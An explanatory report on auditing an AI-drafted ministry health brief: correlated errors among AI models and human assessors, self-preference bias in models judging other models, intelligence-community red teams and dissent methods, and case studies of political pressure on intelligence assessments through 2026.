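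The wording of doubt also matters. In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment suggests that phrases like "we judge", which the official removed from the public paper on Iraq as a change of style, can affect how much people believe.

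Stronger measures force readers to think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several with 199 people. One made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose a display, although it is often the only thing measured in a pilot project.

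A reasonable compromise for the ministry is to have the editor who approves the brief do the checking instead of the minister. Each morning, before releasing the brief, the software could require the editor to open the full reports behind three randomly chosen claims and record a verdict on each. At three minutes a claim, this takes nine minutes. The minister's copy would show the number of reports received and the number unread at the top, and would state any doubt or dissent in the same sentence as the claim it affects.

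## Obtaining a second opinion that does not share the first one's errors

A second AI model could check the ministry's morning brief for a few dollars a day, and a second analyst could do it for a salary. Either check is less useful if the checker tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the synthesizer. Such mistakes are called correlated errors, and they make agreement between assessors or models weaker evidence than it seems.

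### What shared mistakes do to a majority vote

Suppose three assessors each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 percent of the time, and the ministry accepts the majority's answer. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three opinions are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote roughly halves the error rate, to 10.4 percent. If the three always make identical mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time, and a ministry gains nothing by consulting more than one.

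Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in 60 percent of cases all three rely on the same report or assumption, so they are right or wrong together, and that they err independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong about 16 percent of the time:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.104 = 0.1616

Adding more assessors would not help much. With a hundred of them, the majority would almost always be right in the independent cases, but it would still be wrong in a fifth of the shared ones, or 12 percent of all cases. To get the error rate below that, the ministry has to change what the assessors have in common.

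Shared mistakes do even more damage to the value of unanimous agreement.

| Three assessors, each wrong 20% of the time | Majority is wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Same error or success in 60% of cases | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| Identical errors | 20% | 20% |

A minister who hears that three analysts agree and assumes they are independent could underestimate the chance of a mistake by a factor of ten.

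### A warning from software engineering

In the 1970s, engineers proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The engineers assumed that the teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities, working from the same specification without talking to each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version passed 200 trial runs and then ran on a million simulated inputs.

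Each program was very reliable on its own, but there were 1,255 inputs on which more than one failed, about ten times as many as if the failures had been independent. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult geometry without copying from one another.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Using three programming languages, 23 models produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the trial runs. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. One common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and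 in programs written by agents from several companies.

Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one terrible program had caused more than half of the failures in the single-program average, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times per million inputs. Voting protects well against one bad assessor but poorly against a mistake that most assessors are prone to make.

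### How alike AI models are

Buying the second model from a different company makes its errors only partly independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The two most accurate models on the market may therefore be a poor pair for checking each other's work.

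Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which resembles the ministry's choice of reports for the brief. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. If the ministry's first model ranks the nurse's report too low to mention, a second and third may well do the same.

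A panel of models is worth fewer opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models like them could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others.

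Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. They also repeated each other's mistakes, but less often.

A vote among models cannot pick the right answer if none of them has given it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems, and the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

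A ministry may have to choose between a second model that is more accurate and one that is more different from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two checkers will both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts alone, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests on 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from one family and 0.26 for two from different families. If each checker alone accepts 10 percent of false claims, the pair from one family would let through 4.2 percent and the mixed pair 3.3 percent. A pair from one family in which one checker accepts only 5 percent would let through 2.9 percent, slightly less than the mixed pair.

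The results for mixing model families were no more encouraging. Gorbett and colleagues measured those correlations with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of probe, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

In all these tests, the models had right answers to choose from, but a synthesizer also has to come up with possible explanations. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave dozens of models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 percent similar on average, and two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

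Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one request share a subject and vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. They also note that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Both objections are fair, but they do not explain the whole effect. Pairs of the original answers passed a high similarity threshold two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the answers used a river.

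Researchers have found that changes to the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. With almost no extra effort, the ministry can ask its synthesizer for several explanations of the failed malaria treatments. A longer list makes it more likely that someone will consider drug resistance, but the model may still rank the explanations wrongly.

### Models that judge other models

A model that compares two summaries may also prefer its own style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured themselves, including some whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. The answers carried no names, so hiding authorship did not prevent the bias.

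The preference extends to other models in the same family. In tests on older models, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Familiarity may explain part of this, since the judges favoured text they found easier to predict. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, as the judges changed their choice 55 percent of the time when the two answers were swapped.

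Other data suggest a broader bias toward model-written text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. He found no detectable preference for a model's own text, though the data could not rule out a small one. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time.

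The ministry should therefore not ask any model whether the synthesizer's summary is better than an epidemiologist's. It is safer to ask narrow questions, such as whether a given report supports a given sentence, and to run any comparison twice, switching the order of the two items.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The ministry asks two models, separately, whether malaria cases rose last week and whether they fell. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses any error that the two models make consistently, such as both saying that cases fell when they rose.

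### Team B and the Red Cell

Intelligence services sought independent opinions long before they had AI models. In the mid-1970s, critics including the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside panels read the intelligence agencies' secret evidence and write rival assessments. Two panels dealt with technical questions about air defence and missile accuracy. A third, now known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet intentions.

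Team B's own report acknowledged that the organizers chose its members because they took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also criticized the CIA for assuming that those leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did, which was a reasonable complaint about method.

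The panel's own forecasts were poor. Cahn (1993) notes in *Team B* that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed a system that could. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, reviewed the declassified record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* (2003). He concluded that nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the estimate were wrong, and that its corrections always exaggerated the danger.

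Team B's errors differed from the CIA's, but a second assessor also has to be reasonably accurate. If an institution picks assessors for the conclusion they are likely to reach, it learns very little when they reach it.

The CIA tried a less combative approach with its Red Cell, which George Tenet created the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He asked a small group of analysts to write short, speculative papers on possibilities that others had neglected. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, the Red Cell considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such papers can widen the range of ideas without being presented as rival estimates. The CIA has not published any measurement of whether they improve forecasts or decisions.

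A challenge can also reduce confidence in a correct judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, discuss the estimates President Obama received before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Some analysts put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95 percent, while a red team went as low as 40 percent. He was there, though one case cannot show whose estimates were better in general. The red team was judging much the same circumstantial evidence as the other analysts, so its lower estimate added doubt but little information.

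### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an institution can produce useful dissent by assigning someone to disagree. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several kinds of assigned devil's advocate. Groups that faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas. In an experiment reported in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001), a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

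Role-played dissent is still better than easy agreement. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986), business students worked on a company's strategy, and groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found that both role-played and real dissent reduced people's tendency to look only for supporting information, but that real dissent reduced it more.

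These were short experiments with invented problems, so they can't show how a permanent office like Israel's review department will perform after years of objecting. They do suggest looking for someone who already disagrees before assigning anyone to pretend to disagree. If five epidemiologists separately write down the chance of drug resistance, and one writes 30 percent while the others write 2 percent, the ministry can ask the dissenter for reasons.

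### Structured analytic techniques

Agencies also teach analysts step-by-step methods for challenging their own thinking. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst then tries to reject explanations, and favours the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

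Controlled tests of Heuer's method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), have been disappointing, although it sounds like a good remedy for the reasoning behind the Iraq estimate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave 50 analysts a problem with a known correct probability. The half who had just learned the method and used it were slightly less accurate than the half who worked as they liked. Whitesmith (2019), in *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias*, found that the method did not reduce the tendency to favour an initial belief. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found a reduction, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

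The table may still help a later reviewer see which explanations the analyst considered. Mandel and colleagues did improve accuracy in their experiment by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61 percent. A ministry could do the same in a spreadsheet if its analysts have written down separate judgments.

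### Pfaff's case for several models and human judgment

In June 2026 Debora Pfaff, a professor at National Intelligence University, argued that generative AI may make analysts think more alike by pushing them towards the most common interpretation. The safeguards she recommended included using several models together with human judgment.

The evidence for the first part of her argument is suggestive. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some writers story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. The experiment did not involve intelligence analysts, who have evidence to constrain them and colleagues to argue with. The most common interpretation is also often correct, so pushing analysts towards it may improve their average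 accuracy while making rare events easier to miss.

The evidence for her remedy is stronger for adding people than for adding models alone. The studies by Kim, Kohli and Gorbett and their colleagues give little reason to expect much from more models. *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of five models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes.

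By contrast, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The most likely explanation for the difference is the order of work. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, the doctors and models worked separately and a computer combined their answers. In a typical experiment from the review, people see the AI's answer and then decide what to do with it.

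Seeing other people's answers has a similar effect. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked students factual questions several times. Students who saw one another's estimates gave answers that were closer together but no more accurate as a group. Pfaff's remedy therefore needs a rule that people write down their judgments before they see the synthesizer's.

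### Buying independence in the right order

The ministry should spend first on different evidence, because a faulty report can mislead every person and model that reads it. American agencies agreed about Iraq's biological weapons partly because they relied on the same source. For malaria, staff could phone ten clinics a week, chosen at random nationwide, and ask what has surprised them. The ministry could also pay for laboratory tests on two patients a week whose treatment has failed, whether or not the brief mentions treatment failures.

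The next option is to use different people and methods. The drug-resistance team can read the border clinics' reports itself and record a probability and the main reason for it each day. Separately, a statistician can count how many patients return for a second course of malaria drugs. That count doesn't depend on how a nurse words her suspicions, so it can catch a problem that both the team and the synthesizer missed in the reports.

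A second model should come last. It needs to start from the raw reports, since a model that checks only the finished brief will miss whatever the brief left out. It should also have its own retrieval system and system prompt. If both models use the same search index, and the nurse's passage ranks 63rd when the cut-off is 50, neither will retrieve it.

The software can enforce the timing by withholding the day's brief from the drug-resistance team and the statistician until each has submitted a judgment. They can then discuss the case and change their minds, but their first judgments stay on file.

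| Addition | Weekly staff time | Other weekly cost | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten phone calls and two laboratory tests | 2.5 hours | $1,000 | Errors and gaps in the written reports |
| Team reads 60 raw reports a day | 14 hours | None | Missed reports, lost caveats, misreadings |
| Statistician counts repeat prescriptions | 2 hours | None | Patterns that no single report shows |
| Second model reads every report | 1.4 hours | About $17 | Mistakes peculiar to the first model |

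The table assumes 15 minutes per call, $500 per test and $5 per million tokens of model use. The staff time for the second model assumes four disputed claims a day, each taking three minutes to look into. The four additions take about 20 hours a week, compared with 280 hours for reading every report by hand. The second model needs the least staff time, so an institution may be tempted to buy only that one.

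When the assessors disagree, a majority vote would discard the disagreement, which is the most useful thing they have produced. Someone should find out whether they read different reports or drew different conclusions from the same ones, and the brief should give both views with the reason for the difference. Leaders may find this irritating. Oren recounts that when Israel's military intelligence said one thing in a briefing and another in its paper, Moshe Dayan remarked that there might be several such agencies. A sentence explaining the difference would have been more useful to him than two accounts with no reference to each other.

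### Measuring the overlap on past cases

The ministry can find out how independent its assessors are by testing them on questions it can already answer. For example, it could collect 200 past questions about outbreaks and failed treatments. For each one, the synthesizer, a second model and the drug-resistance team would see only the reports that had arrived by a certain date, and answer separately. The cases should be unpublished or more recent than the models' training data, because otherwise a model may remember what happened.

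Suppose the synthesizer is wrong on 40 of the 200, and the others do as follows.

| Second assessor | Wrong answers | Wrong on the same cases as the synthesizer | Expected if independent | Synthesizer's errors it exposes | Disputes when the synthesizer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 40 | 28 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Drug-resistance team | 50 | 16 | 10 | 24 | 34 |

The correlation between two assessors' errors is the share of cases that both get wrong, minus the share expected from independent errors, divided by a term that adjusts for their error rates. For the two models it is:

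(0.14 − 0.2 × 0.2) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

For the synthesizer and the team it is only 0.17. The team is less accurate than the second model but exposes twice as many of the synthesizer's errors. It also raises 34 disputes in which the synthesizer was right, so the ministry must settle 58 disputes to find 24 errors.

These results are rough because they are based on only 40 errors. The second model's true rate of exposing errors could be from about 17 to 47 percent, and the team's from 43 to 75 percent. The results are precise enough to support preferring the team, but not to rank two models that expose 12 and 15 of the 40 errors.

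The ministry should also count the cases that all three got wrong. If there are 12, no vote among these assessors could have been right more than 94 percent of the time. Staff should read those 12 closely to see whether the reports were misleading. If they were, the ministry needs more phone calls and laboratory tests; otherwise, it needs an assessor who interprets the reports differently.

Preparing the cases would take about 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The team would need 100 hours to answer them at half an hour each, and another 30 to score all 600 answers at three minutes each. If each case contains 50 reports of 300 words, model fees would be about $20 per model. Chen's reported experiments, which covered 67 models, cost about $270 in fees. The 180 hours of staff time are a bigger burden than the fees, but the ministry would have to do most of that work only once. To test a replacement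 model later, it could reuse the cases and the team's answers, and would need about ten hours to score the new model's answers.

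## Recognizing political pressure on a central assessment

A second opinion helps only if the person who holds it is willing to state it. Suppose the health minister has publicly promised that the standard malaria drug works. An epidemiologist who puts the chance of resistance at 30 percent may write that number in the log and then say nothing at the meeting.

Politicization means changing what an assessment says or omits to suit a leader's or an assessor's preferences. People can do this without anyone ordering a lie, so an auditor who looks only for such an order will usually find nothing.

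### How pressure works without an order

In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes a crude case from her time as a junior analyst in Baghdad. In March 2005, a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest for his call with the president. She printed it. Curlee, who later worked in the White House under Joe Biden and Donald Trump, thinks such direct manipulation is the easiest kind to recognize and perhaps the rarest.

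Subtler methods of pressure, such as choosing the question, can leave every sentence of an assessment true. If the minister asks only whether any laboratory has confirmed resistance in the capital, the honest answer may be no, and the assessment may leave out how likely resistance is at the border, which could be alarming.

Another is to keep asking for rewrites. Suppose each new draft has a 20 percent chance of giving the answer a leader wants, and the leader stops asking once one does. The chance of getting that answer within five drafts is:

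1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

An AI synthesizer can give different outputs for the same request, so an aide could get five drafts in a few minutes and keep only the last. A human office might need two weeks to write that many, and its staff would notice the political pressure.

Editors can also demand more evidence for unwelcome findings. Suppose analysts write 50 reassuring drafts and 50 worrying ones, all equally well supported, and editors ask for a second source only when a draft is worrying. If they approve 40 of the reassuring drafts and 20 of the worrying ones, the leader will read twice as many reassuring reports as worrying ones, even though each one would pass a fact-check.

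If managers promote people who agree with them, they need less political pressure over time. More of the office sincerely shares their view each year, and the others learn which findings cause trouble and stop proposing them. An AI synthesizer has no career to protect, but the people who run it do, and anyone who can edit its system prompt can apply pressure that way.

Each of these methods looks like ordinary editing, because good editors also send back weak drafts and ask for more evidence. Analysts also need to know what leaders are worried about, or nobody will read their work. Curlee cites Richard Betts's observation that analysts and leaders often accuse each other of politicization when they simply disagree. The useful test is whether welcome and unwelcome findings get the same treatment.

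### Why leaders want the central summary to agree

The political scientist Joshua Rovner offers an explanation in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) for why leaders would try to change an assessment they are free to ignore. As Curlee summarizes it, a leader oversells a policy, stakes his credibility on a threat, and then needs the analysis to match. Rovner expects pressure when a leader has made a public commitment and faces opponents strong enough to endanger it, because a disagreement with the intelligence agencies then becomes a political problem.

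The Vietnam War fits this account well. In June 1964 the CIA's estimators doubted that losing South Vietnam would quickly lead to communist takeovers in neighbouring countries. President Lyndon Johnson largely ignored them. By 1967 he had publicly promised progress, and opposition to the war was growing. American commanders in Saigon wanted to keep the official count of enemy forces below about 300,000, while the CIA analyst Samuel Adams argued for a much higher figure.

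The CIA gave way, and that November's estimate left part-time militias out of the total. The commanders had a reasonable argument that poorly armed villagers did not belong in a count of combat troops. But General Creighton Abrams also warned in a cable about what reporters would conclude from a higher number, a concern that had nothing to do with how many fighters there were.

A single authoritative summary is a more valuable target for political pressure than several competing ones because a leader has to sway only one assessor. If each assessor has a 30 percent chance of giving way under pressure, three who decide independently will all give way only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³).

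The advantage of rival assessments disappears if the leader can publish one and keep the others secret. If each of the three has an independent 30 percent chance of giving way to pressure, the chance that at least one does is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). Rival assessments therefore protect readers who see all of them, but make it easier to mislead readers who see only the one the leader picks.

In 1969, Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, was telling Congress that the Soviet Union wanted the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. A paragraph in a draft intelligence estimate contradicted this. After Laird's office objected, the CIA director, Richard Helms, removed the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a footnote, so readers still saw the argument.

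### Robert Gates and the plot against the Pope

In 1991 President George H. W. Bush nominated Robert Gates to lead the CIA. Gates had run its analysis directorate from 1982 to 1986 under William Casey, a director with strong views about Soviet misconduct. At the Senate hearings, several former analysts accused Gates of slanting work on the Soviet Union to please Casey.

Much of the argument concerned an April 1985 paper about the Turkish gunman who shot Pope John Paul II in 1981. The paper, subtitled *The Case for Soviet Involvement*, presented only the evidence for that involvement. A covering note to senior officials nevertheless called it a comprehensive examination. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst of Soviet affairs, told the senators that Gates had strengthened the paper's main judgments and removed a note explaining its limited scope. Gates denied this, and people who had worked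 on the paper supported him.

The CIA had reviewed the paper internally a few months after it came out. The reviewers found that almost nobody at working level except the main authors agreed with its thrust. They attributed this less to orders from Casey or Gates than to managers one or two levels down, who had tried to deliver what they thought the two men wanted. In 1986 an Italian court acquitted the Bulgarians accused of organizing the shooting, for lack of evidence.

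The finding against the paper does not depend on who was right about Gates. A reader given only the case for Soviet involvement could not judge how strong it was, no matter who decided to leave out the rest.

After the Senate confirmed Gates by 64 votes to 31, he set up a task force on politicization. More than half of the CIA employees who answered its questionnaire thought people forced papers to fit a superior's supposed view often enough to be a concern. In March 1992 Gates announced reforms that included an ombudsman to hear such complaints.

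### Central Command's reports on Islamic State

In 2015, analysts at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that senior intelligence officers were making the war against Islamic State look more successful than it was. More than 50 analysts reportedly supported the complaint. Some objected that pessimistic findings got closer scrutiny than optimistic ones.

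A task force of House Republicans largely agreed with them in August 2016, finding that the command's assessments were consistently more positive than those of other agencies. In a survey, 40 percent of the command's analysts who responded said someone had tried to distort or suppress intelligence in the previous year. Democrats on the House intelligence committee criticized the command's process as too insular but found no politicization by the White House.

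The inspector general reached a different conclusion in January 2017 after interviewing 120 witnesses. Investigators did not substantiate the most serious allegation, that anyone had falsified intelligence, and did not find that senior officers had deliberately distorted it. They did find that analysts widely believed their leaders were trying to distort it, and they blamed much of that belief on poor management and communication. The officers said in their defence that they were enforcing standards and correcting weak drafts.

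Both inquiries can be right, because the inspector general examined individuals' conduct and intentions, while the task force compared the command's output with other agencies' work. An editor who believes a campaign is succeeding may ask harder questions about bad news than about good news, and so give readers a slanted picture without intending to mislead anyone.

Omission is even harder to investigate. The Intercept (2024) describes a study by the research organization RAND that quotes John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst. He said that intelligence in the Obama years suffered from "politicization by omission" because regular updates left out subjects when the findings might displease superiors.

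### The Venezuela assessment

In January 2025, days after Trump began his second term, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request herself, writes that the question matched nearly word for word the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy country.

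The council concluded that the gang had not entered the United States at the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which undercut the administration's case in court. Joe Kent, chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the conclusion. In emails that The New York Times reported in May 2025, Kent asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president.

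The council kept its conclusion. In May Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. AM 920 The Answer's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials* describes Collins as one of the agencies' leading authorities on East Asia and Langan-Riekhof as an expert on the Middle East.

Gabbard's office defended the dismissals as part of ending the politicization of intelligence. The administration could also point out that the assessment was not unanimous, since the FBI thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members travel. That was a good reason to record the FBI's view, which the council did. But Kent wanted changes because of how critics might use the document, which has no bearing on whether it was accurate.

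### The retractions of February 2026

On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 finished assessments to be retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had selected them from hundreds of reports written over the past decade. An internal review led by the deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed that they fell short of the agency's standards and were not independent of political considerations.

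The agency published three of the 19 in redacted form. These three covered women's role in white extremist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Ratcliffe said the released products did not meet the agency's standards of impartiality.

Brian O'Neill, who once reviewed items for the President's Daily Brief, read the same three reports and disagreed. In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, he writes that the reports contained clear judgments, cited reporting and recommended no policy. He argues that a subject's political sensitivity is not evidence of bias, because analysts write about what policymakers ask about.

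Both sides appealed to the same standards of analysis. The CIA's announcement did not identify which sentences violated them, so its case is hard to check. O'Neill judged only three reports, so he cannot vouch for the other 16. A blind test could have done more to settle the argument. Reviewers with different politics could have scored the 19 alongside similar reports on other subjects, without knowing which ones the board had chosen.

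The administration has better evidence for its wider claim that earlier analysis was sometimes slanted. In 2025 Ratcliffe released a review of the agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Curlee, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the review found real problems, including a rushed schedule and the use of the Steele dossier's unproven allegations despite senior analysts' objections. But she notes that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had supported the assessment. O'Neill adds that Ratcliffe's review did not reject the assessment's main finding.

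In January 2021, Barry Zulauf, then the intelligence agencies' ombudsman for analysis, told the Senate that analysts of China had applied a different standard from analysts of Russia when judging interference in the 2020 election. He said some had seemed reluctant to put forward findings that might support Trump administration policies they disliked. He also criticized leaders for misrepresenting analysts' work. An auditor should therefore look for slant by analysts as well as pressure from leaders.

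The dispute over China returned in July 2026, when Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The White House declassified reports to support him. The agencies had concluded that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". According to Curlee, one three-page CIA note in the release had no date, serial number, author's office or description of its sources. Publishing raw reports can expose a bad assessment, but readers need those details to judge whether the reports do so.

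### The staff removals of 2026

Trump's allies had long wanted a smaller Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that some former intelligence officials also think it grew far beyond what Congress intended. The office had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and little more than half that number by July 2026.

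About 200 of the departures came after 1 June 2026. It is unclear how many happened under Gabbard and how many under Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no previous national security experience who became acting director on 19 June. A source told CBS News for *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* that the people in one early round of departures had no tasks or outdated ones. But about 20 people also left the National Intelligence Council, by choice or otherwise, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, whose tasks were not outdated.

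Supporters say the removals reduced duplication and broke up a staff hostile to an elected president. Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) reports that Trump has said he would remove "corrupt actors" from the agencies. Critics say staff learn from dismissals to keep quiet. Curlee also reports that the administration revoked 51 clearances on Trump's first day and 37 more in August 2025. Without a clearance, an intelligence officer can lose both a government job and later work as a contractor.

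The most direct evidence about silence comes from the CIA ombudsman's annual survey. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that many more employees than before said they feared political influence on analysis. The CIA has not published the results, and nobody outside the agency knows how many people responded.

A low response rate matters because worried people may be more likely to respond. Suppose 20 of an office's 100 analysts answer a survey and 10 of them are worried. The true share could be anywhere from 10 percent, if nobody else is worried, to 90 percent, if everybody else is. A rise from year to year is more informative, as long as similar people respond each time.

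Frightened analysts may also still give warnings. Curlee links the pressure to the White House's apparent surprise when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Yet the Inquirer reports that Trump dismissed intelligence analysis of Iran's likely reaction to American and Israeli attacks, so someone had evidently written it. The public record gives good reason to expect that analysts have become more cautious, but it does not yet show how many warnings they withheld.

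Jay Clayton, a former prosecutor, became Director of National Intelligence in August and has reversed some of this. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) quotes a 6 November NBC News report that he was asking some former staff to return. But Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) reported on 23 November that the CIA was reluctant to lend analysts to the National Intelligence Council. Intelligence Online also expects the new Democratic majority in Congress to question Ratcliffe about politicization (*La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms*, 2026).

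### Warning signs an auditor can count

The cases suggest several things a ministry could record from the first day. None proves politicization, and each has an innocent explanation that an auditor should check.

| What to count | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by direction | Most make the brief more reassuring | First drafts were too alarming | Compare both versions with later events |
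| Time and sources required | Bad news needs more of both | Bad news had weaker evidence | Have outsiders rate the evidence |
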